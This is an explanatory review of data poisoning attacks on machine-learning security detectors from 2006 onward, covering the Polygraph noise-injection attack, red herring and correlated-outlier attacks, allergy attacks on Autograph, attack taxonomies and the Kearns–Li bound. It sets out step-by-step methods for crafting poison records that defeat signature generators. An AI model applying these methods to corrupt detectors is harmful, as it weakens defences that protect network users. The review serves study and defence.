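# Data Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in Cybersecurity, from 2006 Onward

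## How security detectors learn, and how an attacker reaches their training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training records to change how a machine learning model behaves. Researchers first developed these attacks against security software, which is unusually exposed. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and malware classifiers learn from examples because hand-written rules often miss new attacks. The examples come from email, network traffic and uploaded files, so spammers and intruders can add their own.

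The two founding cases were laboratory demonstrations by researchers. In 2006 one group fed false traffic to Polygraph, a program that generates signatures for recognising worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). In 2008 a group at Berkeley mis-trained the spam filter SpamBayes, and *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes the experiments. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning of a system in public use to 2016, when Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. It adds that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

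### One record's way through the pipeline

The training pipeline runs from collecting records through labelling and training to deployment and retraining. An outsider can add to the training set most directly at the collection step. For example, a security company downloads program files from a malware-sharing platform that accepts uploads from the public. Similarly, a spam filter collects whatever arrives in the mailbox, and a network intrusion detector collects whatever crosses the network.

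Next the file needs a label, benign or malicious. The label source, which assigns it, might be a set of antivirus engines for an uploaded file, the user for a piece of mail, or sometimes a honeypot (a decoy machine with no legitimate visitors) for network traffic. The attacker often cannot set this label. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a separate restriction, the "label limit", and give uploaded malware as their example. An attacker who knows how the label source decides can still pick records that will get the label they want. They can also send poison whose label is correct but whose features mislead the learner, which later papers call "clean-label" poison.

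The pipeline then reduces the file to features, which are measurements such as its size or the text strings it contains. Outsiders have no access to this step, but it discards information, and an attacker can exploit that loss. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from spam. A sales pitch reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A harmless message could read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two, so training it on the harmless message as legitimate mail in effect teaches it to accept the sales pitch.

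A training algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the rule *f* that minimises the total penalty, Σ ℓ(*f*(x), y), where x is a record's features, y is its label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum includes every training record, regardless of who wrote it. The method also assumes stationarity, meaning that future records will come from the same distribution as past ones. An attacker who controls some of the records can deliberately violate that assumption.

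After deployment, the detector judges new files, and its owner eventually retrains it on some of them. Each retraining gives the attacker another chance to poison the detector. The attacker has to get the poison into a training run before releasing the spam or malware it is meant to help.

An obvious precaution is to retrain only on records that the current detector already accepts as normal. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, calculated how well this protects a very simple detector, which draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training records and flags everything outside. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that is now well outside the sphere. They send records at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the intrusion. The detector accepts these and retrains, which moves the sphere towards the intrusion,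 and the attacker repeats the process from the new edge. If the detector began with N records, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N × (exp(D) − 1) poison records, where exp is the exponential function. With 1,000 initial records, that minimum is about 1,700 for one radius and 6,400 for two. The precaution therefore means that large shifts need many poison records, but it doesn't prevent them. The calculation assumes that every new record comes from the attacker, and legitimate traffic arriving at the same time would slow the shift.

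### A threshold that moves

A smaller example shows how poisoned training data leads to a wrong decision. Suppose a detector gives each file a suspicion score and learns only the threshold above which it blocks a file. Its training data contains 100 benign files with a mean score of 2 and 100 malicious files with a mean score of 8, and it sets the threshold midway between the two means, at 5. It therefore blocks a piece of malware that scores 5.5.

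The attacker now gets 20 poison records into the training set, each with a score of 10 and the label "benign". The benign mean becomes (100 × 2 + 20 × 10) / 120, or 3.33. The midpoint between 3.33 and 8 is 5.67, so the malware scoring 5.5 passes. The malware, the scoring and the training code are unchanged. The poison labels can even be correct, since an odd but harmless installer might score 10.

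The poison fraction, meaning poison records as a share of all training records, is 20 out of 220, or 9.1%. As a share of the benign records alone, it is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%, so a percentage is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. The damage also depends on how extreme the poison records are. If the scale allowed scores of 100, two poison records at that score would raise the benign mean to 3.92 and the threshold to 5.96. Those two records would make up under 1% of the training set, yet cause a larger shift than the original twenty did. This detector is fragile mainly because it relies on a mean, which a few distant records can change substantially.

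The owner might not notice the gap, because the detector's accuracy on genuine malicious records hardly changes if few of them score between 5 and 5.67. In that case, the gap matters only to someone who knows about it.

Evasion also gets malware past the detector, but it leaves the training data unchanged. The malware's author rewrites the file until it scores 4.9, below the unchanged threshold of 5, which helps only that file. Poisoning raises the threshold, so every file that scores between the old threshold and the new one gets through, whoever wrote it, for as long as the poisoned data stays in the training set.

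### Two ways of sorting the attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that much later work in this field still builds on. The first of its three axes is influence on training. "Causative" attacks, such as poisoning, change what the detector learns through its training data, while "exploratory" attacks, such as evasion, probe or analyse the finished detector without affecting its training.

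The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack produces false negatives, malicious activity that the detector passes as legitimate. An availability attack produces so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. The 2006 definition of an availability attack counted both false negatives and false positives, legitimate activity that the detector flags as malicious. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues revised the definition to focus mainly on false positives. This narrower definition fits the practical concern better, because owners will switch off a filter that blocks ordinary mail.

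The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a broad class of inputs. For attacks on training, the second and third axes combine as follows.

| | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Lets one chosen intrusion through | Makes the system unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | Lets at least one intrusion through, no matter which | Makes the detector unusable in general |

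The threshold example was an integrity attack, and a targeted one if the attacker had a single file in mind. The attacker could make it an availability attack by giving the 20 poison records a score of 0 and the label "malicious". The malicious mean then falls from 8 to 6.67 and the threshold to 4.33, so a legitimate file scoring 4.5 is now blocked. Availability attacks can also be targeted. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's sales traffic.

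Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks differently. They begin with the stage at which the attack happens, training or deployment, which roughly matches the influence axis. They keep availability and integrity as attacker goals and add a third, privacy compromise, for attacks that extract information about the training data or the model. They treat control of the training data, the model parameters, the source code and the deployed model's inputs as separate capabilities, along with the ability to send queries and read the answers. They also grade what the attacker knows, from "white-box" (everything) to "black-box" (little or nothing), and class the 2006 and 2008 demonstrations as white-box. Few real attackers would know that much, but security researchers often assume it deliberately because overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

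Within poisoning they distinguish four classes:

- availability poisoning, which degrades the model across the board;
- targeted poisoning, which changes its answer on a few chosen samples;
- backdoor poisoning, which teaches it to give the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model directly and which therefore need not involve training data at all.

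The newer NIST scheme better describes what an attacker must be able to do. A backdoor, for instance, requires control over both training records and the later input that carries the trigger, a requirement the 2006 axes do not cover. But the NIST scheme no longer treats specificity as an independent choice, since availability poisoning is typically indiscriminate and targeted poisoning violates integrity. The merchant's attempt to block one competitor's traffic therefore fits neither class well. Vassilev and colleagues classify both the Polygraph and the SpamBayes attacks under availability, but the older axes describe an attack aimed at particular messages more exactly.

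### The Kearns and Li limit

A theoretical limit on how much malicious data any learner can withstand predates all of these attacks. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studied a learner that requests examples one at a time. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary instead of the genuine source. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. The learner must, with high probability, produce a rule whose error on fresh genuine examples is below some level *e*.

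No learner can guarantee this if the attacker controls a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) or more of the examples. For *e* = 10% the fraction is 0.1/1.1, about 9.1%.

A small example shows why. Two candidate rules agree on 90% of all files but disagree on whether the other 10%, say installers of a certain kind, are benign. Among 100 genuine examples, about 10 are such installers, correctly labelled. The attacker adds 10 more with the opposite label, so the learner sees 10 installers labelled benign and 10 labelled malicious. If the other rule were correct, the attacker could produce the same mixture. The learner therefore cannot tell from the data which rule is correct, and whichever it picks will misclassify about 10% of all files if the other is correct. The attacker supplied 10 of the 110 examples, which is the 9.1%.

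Collecting more data does not help, since genuine and false installers stay in balance however long the list grows. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any sample size and any nontrivial class of rules. Just below the limit, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to *e*/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples that minimum.

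An attacker's errors are more damaging than random ones because the attacker can put every false record where it does the most harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial errors with a benign kind, in which each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to cope with these random flips.

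Security detectors need very low error rates, and when the allowed error rate *e* is small, *e*/(1 + *e*) is almost equal to *e*. A detector that has to guarantee less than 1% error therefore loses that guarantee once an attacker controls about 1% of its training records.

This limit is a worst case over all possible rules and distributions, so a particular detector may withstand 9.1% poisoning or fail well below it. (The 20 poison records among 220 in the threshold example also make up 9.1%, but only by coincidence.) When an attacker controls 1% of the training data, the argument shows only that no learner can guarantee an error below about 1%. Yet Barreno reports that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes unusable, which is a failure of that learner rather than of learning in general. The limit also concerns average error, so an attacker who needs to get only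 one piece of malware through can succeed while barely changing the average.

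## Worm signatures, 2006: false traffic fed to Polygraph

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, spread faster than anyone could respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that it reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Infections by Code Red, a 2001 worm, had doubled about every 37 minutes. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defences had to be automatic.

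Intrusion detection systems at the time recognised worms by signatures, byte patterns that occur in a worm's traffic and rarely anywhere else. Analysts wrote these by hand, usually hours or days after a worm appeared. Several research groups therefore built programs that compared samples of suspicious traffic and extracted what they had in common. The early programs looked for one long string that every copy of the worm contained. A worm's author could defeat them by making the worm polymorphic, so that it encrypted itself differently for each victim and few long strings recurred. In 2005, *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, presented a signature generator that could handle such worms.

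### What a polymorphic worm has to keep constant

A worm spreads by exploiting a flaw in a program, and the flaw determines part of what the worm sends. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed bytes, which they called invariants. Some are part of the protocol, because the request must have the right form to reach the faulty code. Others are the leading bytes of a memory address. Many exploits overwrite the address where a program will continue, and the new address must point to the attacker's code, so its leading bytes hardly vary.

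The main example was an exploit against the Apache web server. It sends a web request with several "Host" headers. The server joins two of them in a buffer that is too small, and the overflow replaces a return address. Every copy must therefore contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice and at least two bytes of the new address (FF BF in hexadecimal), but the rest can be random.

None of these strings makes a good signature on its own. The longest, "HTTP/1.1" with its line break, matched 92.5% of the ordinary web traffic in the Polygraph tests. The two address bytes matched only 0.008%, which was still about ten of the 125,301 test flows (a flow is the content sent over one connection). Polygraph therefore combines several short strings.

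### How Polygraph built its signatures

Polygraph learns from two pools of traffic, one suspicious and one innocuous. A flow classifier, such as a honeypot or port-scan detector, labels each flow by placing it in one of the pools. Newsome and colleagues expected the classifier to make mistakes, and they called innocuous flows in the suspicious pool "noise".

From the suspicious pool Polygraph extracts tokens, which are strings of at least two bytes that recur across flows. It can turn them into three kinds of signature:

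- A conjunction signature is a set of tokens, and a flow matches if it contains all of them in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and flags a flow if the scores of the tokens it contains add up to more than a threshold.

With no noise in the pool, all three signature types caught every copy of the Apache worm. The conjunction signature wrongly matched about three of the 125,301 ordinary flows, the token-subsequence signature about one, and the Bayes signature about ten.

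The score of a token in a Bayes signature is

ln (share of suspicious flows containing it / share of innocuous flows containing it).

"GET" appears in nearly every flow of both pools, so it scores about 0. A token that appears in half of the suspicious flows and one in 10,000 innocuous flows scores ln(5,000), or 8.5. Polygraph tries the signature on both pools and chooses the threshold that misses the fewest suspicious flows while keeping false positives under a cap that the owner sets.

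The other two kinds need tokens that occur in every flow, so one stray flow could eliminate the worm's invariants. Polygraph therefore clusters the suspicious flows, starting with each flow in its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, it computes the signature that the merged pair would have and counts the innocuous flows that signature would match. It merges the pair with the fewest matches and repeats until every remaining merger would cause too many false positives. Each cluster with at least three flows then yields a signature.

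This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best merger available at each step and never undoes one. Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that an early merger based on a coincidence could prevent the right clusters from forming. They accepted the risk because checking every possible clustering would take too long.

### A fake flow beside every worm flow

In 2006, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* how a worm could cause such mergers on purpose. Whenever the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a fake flow, which is the poison record. The fake flow doesn't exploit anything, so the attacker can put almost any content in it, as long as the flow classifier stores it in the suspicious pool.

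Perdisci and colleagues argued that the usual classifiers would label the fake flows as suspicious, along with the real worm flows. A honeypot treats all the traffic it receives as suspicious. A port-scan detector identifies a machine that has probed too many unused addresses and stores everything it sends from then on. A classifier that compares byte frequencies would find nearly the same mix in both flows, because the worm makes the fake from its own bytes. The researchers also considered a double honeynet, which stores only the traffic that an infected honeypot sends out. It would ignore the first fake flow, which infects nothing. But the infected honeypot would then send out both worm flows and fake flows, and the system would store them all.

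The worm builds each fake flow in five steps:

1. It copies the worm flow it is about to send and shuffles the bytes, except for those the protocol requires.
2. It picks a few strings at random from the worm flow, avoiding the true invariants.
3. It writes these strings into the fake, so that the two flows share material that no other flow has.
4. It adds fragments of a common browser string, which are there to mislead the Bayes signature.
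5. It alters any true invariant that the shuffling has produced by accident.

### How the clustering pairs worm with fake

In the experiments, each fake flow shared two random five-byte strings with its worm flow. Polygraph compares possible mergers by counting matches in the innocuous pool, which held 100,459 flows in these tests.

| Possible merger | What the two flows share | Innocuous flows matched |
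|---|---|---|
| Two worm flows | Protocol strings and FF BF | 7 |
| A worm flow and its own fake | Protocol strings and ten random bytes | Almost certainly none |
| A worm flow and another worm flow's fake | Protocol strings | A large share |

The greedy algorithm therefore tends to merge each worm flow with its own fake. The merged signature cannot include FF BF, because the fake doesn't contain it. Once every worm flow is paired, the algorithm stops, because merging further would leave little besides protocol strings. The resulting signatures are useless because they describe random strings, which will be different in the next copy of the worm. With a single fake per worm flow, Polygraph would not even issue these signatures, because each cluster has only two members and the minimum is three.

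The attacker can arrange this without seeing the innocuous pool. If every byte has the same probability *p* of matching by chance, strings with a total length of L bytes match with probability *p* to the power L, so the shared random strings only have to be longer in total than the true invariants. Here the random strings totaled ten bytes and the true invariants two.

The attack can still fail by chance, because worm flows consist mostly of random bytes and long random sequences share short strings. The Apache exploit has roughly 900 free bytes, and two random sequences of that length have about a dozen two-byte matches. A signature that combines one of these matches with FF BF may match no innocuous flow. It then ties with the signature of a worm and its fake, and Perdisci and colleagues assumed that ties break at random. A useful signature survives if enough worm flows merge with each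 other.

### Browser strings and the Bayes signature

The shared random strings do not affect the Bayes signature, which uses every token found in at least 20% of suspicious flows. With one fake per worm flow, the token FF BF still appears in half of the suspicious flows. Sending five fakes with each worm flow would reduce that share to one in six and exclude the token. Perdisci and colleagues found an attack that needs only one or two fakes per worm flow. It leaves the worm's tokens in the signature and makes ordinary traffic score higher than the worm.

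The attacker begins with a string that appears in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests and not in the worm. A rarer string would cause few false positives, and a more common one would score too low. In a sample of 5,000 web flows, Perdisci and colleagues found about 300 suitable strings. Many, such as "Firefox/0.10.1" (in 12.2% of flows) and "shockwave-flash" (11.9%), came from the headers that browsers add to each request.

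A string that occurs in half of the suspicious flows and 12% of ordinary traffic scores ln(0.5/0.12), or 1.4, far less than the address bytes. So the worm cuts the string into overlapping pieces and scatters them through the fake flow. Each piece becomes a token with its own score, and an ordinary request that contains the whole string contains all the pieces.

Perdisci and colleagues published a shortened signature from one of these runs, which used ten worm flows with two fake flows each. Adding up the signature's scores shows the effect.

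| Tokens in the printed signature | Combined score |
|---|---|
| FF BF | 8.47 |
| "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" and the line break | 0.47 |
| **All printed tokens of the worm** | **8.94** |
| Five nine-character pieces of "shockwave-flash" | 5.73 |
| Six shorter pieces of it | 9.88 |
| **All printed pieces of "shockwave-flash"** | **15.61** |

The formula gives 8.47 for FF BF because it occurs in 10 of the 30 suspicious flows and 7 of the 100,459 innocuous ones. A threshold below about 8.9 catches the worm but also blocks ordinary requests that contain "shockwave-flash". A threshold above 15.6 would be needed to let those requests through, but it would also let through every worm flow. The printed list omits some tokens, presumably including the two other nine-character pieces, so the full total for the browser string is probably higher.

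The shorter pieces come from Polygraph's own processing. The worm cut the string only into nine-character pieces, but neighbouring pieces overlap. For example, "ockwave-f" and "ckwave-fl" both contain "ckwave-f". Polygraph drops a token that lies inside a longer one unless the shorter token also occurs often enough elsewhere, and "ckwave-f" does. Polygraph therefore counts the same few letters repeatedly. The printed nine-character pieces alone would not have outscored the worm.

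Polygraph would normally set its threshold to keep false positives under the cap and so miss the worm, which makes this an integrity attack. If the owner insisted on catching the worm, the detector would block a large part of normal traffic, which would make it an availability attack.

Fake flows reach the classifier from many infected machines, and the pieces count as tokens only if they recur in a large share of those flows. All copies of the worm therefore have to use the same browser string at the same time. Perdisci and colleagues suggested that the worm could carry a list of strings and switch between them by the clock, perhaps every ten minutes.

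### What the simulations found

Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. The traffic came from an academic network in October and November 2004. They simulated the Apache worm by filling every free position with random bytes.

The first tests concerned only the Bayes signature and used ten worm flows. With one fake per worm flow, the highest threshold that still caught every worm was 9.5. At that setting the signature also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool, or nearly 11,800 requests. Above it, the signature missed every worm. The false positive rate is very close to the frequency of "shockwave-flash", which suggests that requests containing this string account for most of it. (The threshold of 9.5 is higher than the worm's 8.94 in the printed signature mainly because that signature comes from a run with two fakes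 per worm. FF BF was then in a third of the suspicious flows instead of half, which lowers its score by 0.4.)

The ten fake flows made up 50% of the suspicious pool but only about 0.01% of all training flows. The 50% figure is more informative because Polygraph takes its tokens only from the suspicious pool, so making the innocuous pool ten times bigger would not dilute the poison.

Newsome and colleagues had recommended generating all three kinds of signature and using whichever performed best. An attacker therefore has to defeat all three at once, and Perdisci and colleagues tested such an attack with five worm flows and two pairs of browser strings. They counted a conjunction or token-subsequence signature as defeated if it no longer matched the worm, and the Bayes signature as defeated if it could catch the worm only by flagging more than 1% of the innocuous pool.

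| Signature defeated | "Forwarded-For" and "Modified-Since", one fake | Same strings, two fakes | "Cache-Control" and "Range: bytes", one fake | Same strings, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The percentages come from 45 runs per setting with the first pair of strings and 20 per setting with the second. Both samples are small. The 20%, for example, is 4 of 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%.

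Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times". Their results support this for most of the individual signatures, but at that noise level, with one fake per worm flow, the attack defeated all three signatures together in fewer than half of the runs. Mounting a successful attack in most runs required two fakes per worm flow, or 67% noise. However, their 1% standard for the Bayes signature favored Polygraph, since Newsome and colleagues had set the cap at 0.001% in their own tests.

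If signature generation succeeds only in some runs, a defender might keep rerunning it until it produces a working signature. To counter this, Perdisci and colleagues proposed that the worm also carry some constant strings and later drop them, so that a working conjunction or token-subsequence signature would soon stop matching.

### Random noise and deliberate noise

These results seem to contradict the Polygraph tests, in which the system tolerated noise very well. The Bayes signature worked until noise exceeded 80% of the suspicious pool. Beyond that it failed, because the worm's tokens appeared in fewer than 20% of flows and were left out of the signature. Clustering still grouped the worm flows together at 91% noise (5 worm flows and 50 noise flows), and the resulting signatures missed none of them.

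The difference is that Newsome and colleagues drew their noise flows at random from ordinary web traffic. A random flow shares little with any worm flow except the protocol strings, so the clustering is unlikely to merge them. A fake flow resembles one worm flow more closely than the other worm flows do, and the clustering groups flows by this similarity.

The same applies to the Bayes scores. A string found in 12% of ordinary requests will also be in about 12% of randomly chosen noise flows. However much noise arrives, the string will on average be no more common in the suspicious pool than in the innocuous pool, so its average score will be zero or lower. But the fake flows contain pieces of the same string much more often than ordinary traffic does, so each piece gets a positive score.

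The tolerance of 80% random noise thus measures how often the flow classifier can err by accident, not how many deliberately constructed flows the generator can withstand.

### How far a simulation carries

Perdisci and colleagues tested one exploit, on traffic from one network. Their suspicious pool contained only worm flows and the matching fakes, whereas a real pool would also contain ordinary noise and perhaps other worms, and some fakes might never arrive. They analysed another generator, Nemean, and argued that similar noise would defeat it, but ran no experiments on it. They also found usable strings in Windows file-sharing traffic (29 in NetBIOS over TCP and 58 in NetBIOS over UDP), which suggests that the method is not specific to the web, but they did not test a worm that used these strings.

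Their reliance on a reimplementation is a more serious concern, because small errors in clustering code can have large effects. In *Catch Me, If You Can* (2007), Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna tested Polygraph on a different worm, written in the web language PHP, and first measured a false negative rate of 82.67% for conjunction signatures with clustering. They then found that Polygraph reported inaccurate results when clustering was on, and after they fixed the fault, the rate fell to 15.93%. Perdisci and colleagues report no check of their version against the original program, so their exact percentages for the two clustered signatures deserve some caution. The Bayes result is easier to trust, because anyone can recompute the scores from the formula and the printed signature.

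The threat was also hypothetical. According to Van Gundy and colleagues, no large-scale, highly polymorphic worm had appeared outside the laboratory by 2007.

### Possible countermeasures

Perdisci and colleagues considered filtering out any suspicious flow that contains pieces of common browser strings, but they doubted that this would work. The attacker can choose from hundreds of strings, cut them into pieces of any length and change them over time. Searching for every possible piece would take a lot of computation, and the filter might also remove tokens that a genuine worm signature needs.

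A more promising change is to count each byte of a flow only once when adding up a Bayes score. In the printed signature, every piece of "shockwave-flash" contains the letters "ave", so only one piece could count. The highest-scoring piece adds 1.74, which would leave the request far below the worm's 8.94. Perdisci and colleagues warned that an attacker could respond by using several different strings, cut into pieces that don't overlap. But outweighing the 8.47 of the address bytes would take at least five pieces scoring 1.74 each, and few ordinary requests would contain them all. Perdisci and colleagues also expected the false positive rate to be much lower.

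They did not test this change, and it would not protect the clustering. That might not matter, since one working signature is enough to block the worm. If the Bayes signature survived, an attacker might have to go back to sending five fakes with every worm flow. That is 83% noise, about the level at which random noise also defeats the Bayes signature.

Perdisci and colleagues regarded both changes as partial fixes, because the generator would still learn from flows that an attacker had planted. They wanted a flow classifier that could keep the fake flows out, probably by combining sensors on the network with sensors on the machines under attack. The fake flows exploit nothing, so they enter the suspicious pool only if they are mislabeled. Newsome, Karp and Song replied in *Paragraph* (2006) that a classifier that checks whether a flow really exploits the software would stop this attack.

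## Worm signatures, 2006: misleading samples that are correctly labelled

Newsome and colleagues also showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker, whom they called "delusive", could mislead Polygraph even if such a classifier kept fake flows out of the suspicious pool. The attacker writes the worm and can fill its free bytes with content that misleads the signature generator, even though the samples are correctly labelled.

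The poison records in these attacks are the worm's own flows. They make up the entire suspicious pool, so it contains no unpoisoned malicious samples to outweigh them.

### Red herrings

Polygraph's conjunction signature consists of every token that all the suspicious flows share. In a red herring attack, the worm carries tokens that the exploit does not need. These tokens end up in the signature, and later copies of the worm leave them out. Perdisci and colleagues had suggested a similar trick with constant strings.

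The simplest version is the dropped red herring attack. At first every copy of the worm carries all the spurious tokens, say 400, and the signature requires all of them. The worm then drops one token, and every new copy gets through. When the generator receives one of these copies, it removes that token from the signature, and the worm drops another. The signature catches nothing until the generator has collected about 400 samples. The worm needs some way to detect when a new signature is in use, because dropping a token too early wastes it. Dropping one late does the attack almost no harm.

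The randomised version avoids this coordination. Each copy of the worm includes each of *a* spurious tokens with probability *p*. The expected false negative rate after *s* samples follows in three steps:

1. A spurious token enters the signature only if all *s* samples contain it, which has probability *p*^*s*.
2. The signature therefore contains *a* × *p*^*s* spurious tokens on average.
3. A new copy matches only if it contains all of these tokens, which has probability *p* raised to the power *a* × *p*^*s*.

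The false negative rate is therefore

F = 1 − *p*^(*a* × *p*^*s*).

A higher *p* puts more spurious tokens into the signature but makes each one less likely to be missing from a new copy. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives *s* × ln *p* = −1, so the attacker's best choice is *p* = e^(−1/*s*).

With *a* = 400 and *s* = 100, the best *p* is about 0.990. Each spurious token has a 36.8% chance of appearing in all 100 samples, so the signature contains about 147 of them. A new copy carries all 147 with a probability of about 23%, which means the signature misses 77% of new copies. (Using the average number of tokens in step 3 is an approximation, but here it changes the result by only about 0.1 percentage points.)

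The attacker has to choose *p* in advance, and the best value depends on how many samples the generator will have. The formula gives these false negative rates for 400 spurious tokens:

| *p* | After 10 samples | After 100 samples | After 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | Almost 100% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.990 | 97% | 77% | 3% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% |

Newsome and colleagues also built the attack, using a real exploit against the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and they replaced this padding with 400 two-byte tokens, without making the worm longer. Each token took a fixed value with probability *p* and a random value otherwise. They trained Polygraph's conjunction learner on flows generated this way and tested each signature on 1,000 new flows. The measured false negative rates for *p* = 0.900 and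 0.995 agreed with the formula.

Polygraph's clustering does not help. If it puts all the worm flows in one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, each smaller cluster has at least as many spurious tokens in common, so the signatures are more specific and miss more copies of the worm.

### From 0.5% to 33% of vulnerable machines

To estimate the damage, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that scans internet addresses at random. Their model has one million vulnerable machines and a signature generator that monitors 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses. On average, the worm makes 4.3 million scans for each one that reaches a monitored address. In that time, each vulnerable machine has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being scanned. If no signature works until *s* samples have arrived, the worm will by then have infected about 1 − 0.999^*s* of the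 vulnerable machines.

Assuming that the generator needs five samples to stop an ordinary polymorphic worm, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%, before the generator has enough samples. With 400 dropped red herrings, the generator needs 400 samples, and the worm infects 33%. With the randomised attack at *p* = 0.999, it infects 30.5%.

Most of the assumptions favour the defender. The generator recognises every worm flow it receives, keeps all its earlier samples, and updates the signature on every network instantly. In practice each update would take time, and a worm with 400 red herrings would spread freely during all 400 updates. The model also assumes an inefficient worm. A coordinated worm could avoid scanning any address twice and leave the addresses most likely to be monitored until last.

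However, the 33% depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. With 10,000 addresses instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives 3.9% after 400 samples. The attack's increase in the number of samples needed, from 5 to 400, is the more general result.

### Normal traffic inside the worm

Red herrings do not work against Polygraph's Bayes signature. These spurious tokens raise the worm's score but not the threshold, which Polygraph sets by the false positives in the innocuous pool, where the tokens do not occur. When the worm drops them, its score returns to its original level.

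Newsome and colleagues therefore proposed a second kind of attack, the inseparability attack. The worm carries features of normal traffic, so that no signature can catch it without also blocking legitimate requests. Their main example, the correlated outlier attack, uses tokens that tend to occur together in a small share of normal traffic.

Suppose 5% of normal requests contain ten tokens that other requests lack, and each copy of the worm carries three of the ten, chosen at random. Each token then appears in 30% of suspicious flows and 5% of normal ones, so it scores ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79. Suppose also that the worm's own tokens appear together in one in 10,000 normal flows, which gives them a score of ln(10,000), or 9.2.

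| | Score from the borrowed tokens | Score from the worm's own tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm flow | 3 × 1.79 = 5.4 | 9.2 | 14.6 |
| Normal request of the chosen kind | 10 × 1.79 = 17.9 | 0 | 17.9 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks these normal requests. The owner has to choose between losing 5% of legitimate traffic and missing every copy of the worm. Collecting more samples does not help, because the token frequencies stay the same. The attacker can also choose which legitimate requests to put at risk, making a targeted availability attack possible.

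The attack works because a Bayes signature treats each token as independent evidence. In normal traffic the ten tokens come as a package, yet the signature counts them ten times. In general, the normal requests outscore the worm if

(1 − *b*) × *a* × ln(*b*/*q*) ≥ ln(1/*w*),

where *a* is the number of borrowed tokens, *b* the share of them in each copy of the worm, *q* the frequency of each in normal traffic and *w* the frequency of the worm's own tokens there. In the example, the attack succeeds unless the worm's own tokens are rarer than about one in 280,000 normal flows. The attacker cannot look inside the innocuous pool and has to estimate *q*, but Newsome and colleagues calculated that a wide range of values would work.

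The browser strings of Perdisci and colleagues had a similar effect, but they required fake flows in the suspicious pool. The correlated outlier attack works without fake flows, although they make it easier. If half of the suspicious flows were fakes containing all ten tokens, the worm would not have to carry any of the tokens. The normal requests would score 23.0 and the worm 8.5.

The innocuous pool is also vulnerable. Polygraph recommended filling it with traffic recorded well before the worm's exploit became known, so that an attacker could not plant the exploit's tokens there. But the borrowed tokens are unrelated to the exploit, so a patient attacker could invent some, send them in harmless traffic, and write the worm later.

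Newsome and colleagues expected the attack to also work against Bayesian spam filters. For example, spam could include words that often occur together in job offers, and the filter would then have to let the spam through or block real job offers.

### Allergy attacks

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006), presented at the same conference, described an attack meant to block legitimate traffic. The attacker leads the generator to produce signatures that match ordinary requests, and the network's own filter then rejects those requests. In the 2006 taxonomy this is an availability attack, and it can target as little as a single web page.

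They tested it on Autograph, an earlier signature generator by Kim and Karp (2004). Autograph classifies a machine as a scanner if too many of its connection attempts fail, and then treats that machine's traffic as suspicious. It cuts suspicious flows into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures. To limit false positives, it keeps a blacklist of blocks that it found in normal traffic during training, and it never uses these as signatures.

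The attacking machine first sends connection requests with a combination of settings that never occurs in normal traffic. Most networks reject these requests, so Autograph soon classifies the machine as a scanner. The machine then opens ordinary connections and sends pieces of the web request that the attacker wants to block.

Cutting the request at random points defeats the blacklist. Autograph places block boundaries according to the content, but every block must have a minimum length. If a piece starts just before one of the usual boundaries, a block ending there would be too short, so Autograph extends the first block past that boundary. That block then spans parts of two blacklisted blocks, so it matches neither.

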